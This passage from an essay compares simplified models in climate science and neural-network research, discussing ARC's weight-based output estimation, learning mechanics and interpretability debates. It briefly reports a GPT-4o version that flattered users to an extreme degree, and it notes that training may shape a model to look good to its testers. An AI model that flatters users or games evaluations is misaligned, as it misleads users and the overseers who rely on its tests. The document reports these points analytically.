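It must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this rules out assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a simple argument from the weights gives an average output of zero for a network with 1,024 possible inputs, but the output is 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method with no other information would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, using zero as the average for the other 924 inputs. It could give 1 only with an explanation that covered those inputs too.

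ARC intends these explanations to be used by an algorithm and does not expect people to be able to read them. Complete success could therefore give us reliable predictions without anyone understanding why they hold.

The first detailed results are in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The networks have random weights, and each input is a list of independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single neuron shows what the weights can reveal. If its weights are 3 and 4, the weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing the negative values with zero gives an average activation of

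5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

Sampling would need about 85,000 inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore carry a summary of the distribution from layer to layer, made up of averages, variances, correlations and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. These departures are small in a wide network because each neuron adds up many weakly related terms. If the method keeps cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its average squared error shrinks as 1/n^K, so doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth when K = 3.

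The paper proves that, for networks of fixed depth, a given high accuracy can be reached with about 1/n of the computation that sampling needs. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomials, but the experiments used neurons that replace negative values with zero. The results below are for networks of width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
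|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger when the method tracks cumulants up to order 4 |

Wu and colleagues' method had the greatest advantage over sampling for rare outputs. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below about 1 in 5,700. The method had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer than that.

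The comparison counts arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that better software could avoid. In the current code, minor operations outside this main arithmetic take up most of the running time.

Depth is a more basic problem. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to find better methods, says that the published ones break down as networks get deeper. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes. A contestant's unreviewed report, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), describes the first-phase networks as 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The computing budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary samples.

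All these networks are random and do nothing useful. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest that training had made the weights less random, so the method's guarantees no longer applied. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. In such networks the higher-order cumulants may be the largest, so leaving them out could ruin the estimate.

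The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to handle trained networks by recording structure as it forms during training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. Real inputs are a further difficulty, because researchers cannot work out from a model's weights how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. He is willing to measure this by sampling because, although training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, nothing has shaped people's questions in that way.

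## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The estimates ARC calculates from a network's weights work well for wide random networks and poorly for deep or trained ones. Every small model has limits of this kind, which depend on how it simplifies the full system. Some models let a quantity such as width go to infinity, and some replace many values with an average. Others omit whole parts of the system or are fitted to imitate it.

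| Case | How researchers simplified it | What the result predicted | How they tested it | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of a climate model | Assumed that the effects of single parameter changes add up | Climate sensitivity for millions of untried combinations | Runs with several parameters changed at once | Underestimated the sensitivity of many combinations |
| Warming in one column of air | Averaged over the globe; removed winds, seasons and changes in clouds | About 2 °C for doubled carbon dioxide, before adding the effects of ice and clouds | Detailed radiation calculations and a full climate model | Clouds and regional warming |
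| Cell signalling | Took parameters to zero or infinity | Which parameter changes cancel each other | Compared its fit and predictions with those of the 48-parameter model | Reliable only for the outputs chosen in advance |
| Learning in deep linear networks | Removed the nonlinear functions; took the learning rate to zero | The order and timing of learning | Simulations from random weights, and a network with tanh neurons | Rules that correlations do not reveal; large learning rates |
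| Tuning across widths | Took the width to infinity | The factor by which to change each learning rate | Copied settings from small networks to large ones | Changes in depth and training length |
| Superposition | Removed everything except storing and reading features | When features share dimensions, and how loss falls with width | Small trained networks, then four families of language models | Correlated features |
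| Modular addition | Kept a few waves and dropped the rest | Which parts the network needs | Removed those parts from the network | Networks that use other methods |
| Emulators and simplified networks | Fitted a copy | Outputs for new inputs | Exact solutions and unfamiliar inputs | Some unfamiliar inputs, without warning |

Most of these models predict ratios, orderings and directions of change better than absolute values. The width argument, for example, gives only the factor between two learning rates. The column of air comes closest to producing a number from physics alone, but several of the effects it omits happen to offset one another. A small model therefore reduces the number of runs researchers need and helps them choose which to make, but it rarely replaces the full system.

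Models derived by argument usually fail where one of their stated assumptions is false. Users of the column of air know that it keeps clouds fixed, so they can expect errors where clouds change. Users of the emulator of cosmic structure had no such warning before it got the sideways waves wrong. But stating an assumption does not ensure that anyone checks it. Practitioners had used the width rules for about three years before Kosson and colleagues reported that one of the rules' main assumptions soon stops holding in language models.

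The cases also differ in what the full system is. A climate simulation is itself a model of the Earth, so a small model can match it while both are wrong. A trained network is what researchers want to understand, so a match with it is stronger evidence for the small model. But climate scientists have many models of intermediate complexity between the column and the full simulation. Researchers studying superposition went almost directly from toy networks to language models, where they could check little more than the overlaps between directions and the total loss.

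All these cases are well known because the small models achieved something. Researchers seldom publish models that achieve nothing, so the table cannot be used to estimate how often the approach works.

### Why a false model can explain

The models treat the atmosphere as a single column and networks as infinitely wide, though neither is true. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that one class of models explains because someone can show that the omitted details make no difference. For this class, they reject the obvious account, that models explain by sharing the relevant causes with their targets and leaving out the rest.

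*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends their view, identifies a model of flowing fluids as their main example. The model, a lattice gas automaton, moves particles along a hexagonal grid by a simple rule. No real fluid is built like this, but the particles' average motion matches smooth flow through a pipe, where speed is highest in the middle and falls towards the walls along a parabola. Physicists explain the match by renormalization. They replace each block of neighbouring particles with an average, repeat the step, and see which details disappear. Systems that arrive at the same end point, where further averaging changes nothing, belong to one universality class. To belong to the same class as the lattice gas, a system needs only local interactions, conservation laws and certain symmetries.

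Adding random numbers is a simple version of the procedure. One can count coin tosses as +1 or −1, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by √2 to keep the spread the same. The fourth cumulant, which is zero for a bell curve, is −2 for single tosses. Each round of pairing halves it, so after ten rounds, or 1,024 tosses, it is about −0.002. Dice rolls approach the same bell curve if one subtracts their average and rescales them, and so do almost any independent numbers with a finite variance.

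The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2015 that if the grid explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should equally explain the grid, and no scientist reasons that way. He also argued that reaching the same end point is a feature the systems share, so the new account reduces to the old one. Batterman and Rice also require an explanation to show why such different systems have these features in common. Lange saw no need for this, since a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds.

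The defence replies that Lange mistakes what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is why many different systems behave alike, not why one fluid behaves as it does. The question of whether the grid explains the fluid or the reverse therefore does not arise. And unless someone shows that the details are irrelevant, the match between grid and fluid could be a coincidence. This seems a fair answer to the point about symmetry. The charge of collapse is harder to dismiss, because systems with the same end point do have something in common. But researchers learn this only from the calculation that removes the details, so even on Lange's reading much of the explanation comes from that calculation.

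The column of air fits the view that models explain by sharing causes with the systems they represent. People want to understand the warming of one planet, and the column includes causes that operate there, such as water vapour that blocks infrared radiation. Climate scientists can add a term for a missing cause, such as melting ice. Nobody has shown that the omitted details are irrelevant, and some, such as changes in clouds, clearly matter. Batterman and Rice can accept this, because they claim only that some models explain in the way they describe.

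Their account fits the width rules better, because practitioners are asking about a pattern when they ask why one rule works for many networks. The starting weights can be set by coin tosses or drawn from a bell curve, because a neuron that adds up thousands of terms gives nearly the same result either way. However, there is little proof that such details are irrelevant for networks in training, since Hayou's proof covers only deep linear networks. The width rules look weaker still on the shared-causes view, because the effect they correct for fades early in training.

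### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to give small models of neural networks the kind of theoretical justification that the lattice gas has in physics. They expect such a theory to emerge and call it "learning mechanics". Fourteen researchers wrote the paper, including Jeremy Cohen, Nikhil Ghosh and Eric Michaud, whose own results are part of the evidence.

The paper offers five lines of evidence: solvable models, informative limits, simple empirical laws, hyperparameters that theorists can analyse separately, and behaviour that very different networks share. Of these, the solvable models are still the least realistic. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and lazy networks only in their inputs. Some special cases are nonlinear in both, but there is no general theory of them. The limit the paper discusses most is infinite width.

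Physicists found many laws, such as Kepler's and Boyle's, long before they could derive them, and Simon and colleagues expect deep learning to follow the same pattern. One of their examples is neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden layer of a classifier gives nearly the same activations to all inputs of one class, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. Their directions from that centre are 120 degrees apart with three classes and about 96 degrees apart with ten. Theorists have since explained this arrangement for the usual classification loss with a little weight decay. They have had less success with scaling laws, whose exponents nobody can reliably predict for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues regard such a prediction as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

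The work on hyperparameters includes the width rules, the central flow, and a rule for plain gradient descent on random batches. Under this last rule, training follows nearly the same path if the batch size and learning rate are both doubled and the number of steps is halved. Such rules help theorists as well as practitioners, because they leave fewer settings that could account for a result.

Simon and colleagues take similar behaviour in different networks as a sign that a simple explanation exists. In their example, two quite different network designs for turning random noise into pictures produced almost identical pictures from the same noise. The evidence on whether networks' internal representations are also similar is less clear, because it depends on how similarity is measured.

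Much of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as the grid of a climate model approximates continuous air. Adding neurons or layers is like refining the grid, and a smaller network uses less computing but loses some accuracy. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that no other method could provide.

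The result also depends on how one goes to infinity. With a fixed amount of data, an infinitely large network can fit every training example, and the limit does not reproduce the scaling laws. Theorists therefore often let the size n of a network and the amount of data d grow together. The fraction n/(n + d) shows how a limit can depend on this choice. It tends to 1 if n goes to infinity first and to 0 if d does, but stays at ½ if the two are always equal.

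Superposition raises the same problem. A network with more dimensions than features can represent them without it, so a limit of infinite width would capture superposition only if the number of features grew too. Prieto and colleagues found that the same features can also form different arrangements in networks with different numbers of dimensions. A narrow network can therefore differ qualitatively from a wide one, and such a difference is hard to describe as added noise.

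Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to explain what a network's features mean. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and add a psychology of models that studies abilities, personality and goals. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions, that few of them matter for any one input, and that a mechanism occupies only a small part of the network. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. Interpretability also gives theorists findings to explain.

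For example, Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer trained on modular addition uses sine and cosine waves, and Morwani and colleagues proved that certain simpler networks must use them too.

### Can anyone compress what a network knows?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a network may contain too much for any short explanation to capture. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can work with might have to fit in a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which is often where the risks are. They are criticising mechanistic interpretability, but their argument applies to any small model of what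 a network has learned.

Arbitrary stored facts have no short description. A million random ten-digit phone numbers take up about four megabytes in any encoding. But a network's method for looking up a number could be simple, and so could the rule for how many numbers it can store. Averages and totals are often even easier to describe. A gas has far more molecules than any network has weights, yet a short formula relates its pressure to its volume and temperature. A language model's loss also follows a short formula, although its constants have to be fitted to data.

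Simon and colleagues concede part of the objection, that a theory of learning also needs a theory of data, which does not yet exist. The success with modular addition does little to answer the objection, because that task had a short rule before anyone trained a network on it.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) argues against sceptics in general that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a weak reply to the problem of compression, because HadCM3 is also a program that people wrote, and people still struggle to explain its results.

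The essay *the limited upside of interpretability* makes the related objection that an advanced AI system acting in a complex environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is generally no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. According to the essay, coarser models might still make reliable predictions of limited scope. Climate scientists already work this way. They cannot forecast the weather on a particular day in 2090, but they can estimate how much warmer the decade will be under given emissions.

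### Toy tasks and real ones

Researchers choose toy tasks that they have some hope of solving. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Ziming Liu describes the usual complaint that a toy model's result may not carry over to a real model, or may hold there for a different reason. Addition shows how hard the second possibility is to rule out. Language models and the small network both represent numbers with waves, but nobody has shown that they combine the waves in the same way.

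Liu, who has helped to build several toy models of networks, recommends moving from the toy to the real system in small steps, changing one feature of the network or the data at a time. He describes a student who had reproduced a puzzling effect from a large image-generating network in a tiny network with two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. If the behaviour changes at some step, that step shows what the toy model was missing.

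Others have already taken such steps. Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, and Prieto and colleagues changed only the data for the toy model of superposition. Both teams found that a different result replaced the original one. This supports Liu's method but also shows how soon a toy result can stop holding.

*the pea the mouse and the llm* defends toy tasks by comparing them to laboratory animals. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but researchers still need mice because they can run controlled experiments on them. Held used the same comparison for simple climate models. But mice and people share an evolutionary history, while a toy network and a language model share only a training method and some components. It is an open question whether that is enough for findings about one to apply to the other, so evidence that very different networks learn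 similar things matters to this argument too.

A small model can also be hard to understand. Simulating millions of versions of the three-neuron lobster circuit did not by itself explain why some of them worked, although The Transmitter's *Not playing around* argues that models with just a few neurons remain essential to neuroscience and may be all the field needs.

Potts also advises interpretability researchers to study problems that people care about, not only toy problems that illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will use it.

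### Starting from behaviour

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study networks from the top down. They argue that meteorologists do not follow single molecules and psychologists do not add up the contributions of single neurons. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and change them, for example to make a model more honest. They point out that removing an entire layer often changes a model's behaviour very little, which suggests that single components matter less than their organisation. They use "we" when listing the achievements of this approach, so their essay is not a neutral comparison.

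The argument works better against neuron-by-neuron explanations than against small models in general. The column of air is a top-down model, since it begins with the energy balance of the whole planet. Learning mechanics also deals mostly with totals and averages. Meteorologists can ignore molecules partly because physicists have worked out which molecular properties affect how a fluid flows. Simon and colleagues hope to supply something similar for networks, and expect to need research at every level.

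Behavioural methods have the better practical record so far. Potts, an interpretability enthusiast, admits that he cannot point to a case where interpretability has succeeded in AI safety. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internal mechanisms played a part. To judge the risk of releasing a model in the near term, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

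### The same dispute in climate science

Climate scientists have argued for much longer about how to divide their effort, and they have not agreed either. Katzav and Parker (2015) compare three proposals in *The future of climate modeling*. Held's supporters want hierarchies of simpler models. Others want a few international centres to build models that can calculate cloud systems directly, with cells 1 kilometre across instead of about 50. These models would need 2,500 times as many cells in each layer of the atmosphere and time steps about 50 times shorter, so the computing would grow roughly 125,000-fold. A third group wants more varied models, including some based mainly on statistics.

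Katzav and Parker expect hierarchies to improve understanding considerably at little extra cost, and individual researchers could start work on them without waiting for the rest of the field. Finer grids would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might improve forecasts, but their effect on understanding is hard to predict. Katzav and Parker admit that such estimates are difficult to make.

They also doubt that hierarchies can achieve as much as Held hoped. At some level of the hierarchy, even a simplified model needs uncertain formulas for clouds, and a lesson from a simple model may stop applying once more feedbacks are added. They use Held's own comparison with biology to argue against him. Biologists cannot explain a protein's shape from the way a cell assembles it, because other proteins help it to fold. Only experience can show how far lessons from simple models carry over, and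 the same is true of neural networks.

Simple statistical models could serve as baselines that take little computation. If a detailed simulation predicts something no better than such a model, its extra physics may not be worth the added computation for that purpose. Interpretability researchers made the same kind of comparison when they tested autoencoder features against ordinary probes, and the probes often did at least as well.

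Supporters of more varied models also point out that existing ones are too much alike. Katzav and Parker cite a 2011 analysis in which 24 climate models behaved like only about eight independent ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the Earth than agreement among 24 independent models would be. Developers of neural networks also often use similar data and training methods, so similar representations in many networks may tell us more about that data and those methods than about learning in general. Researchers could test this by training networks on deliberately different data and seeing which similarities remain.
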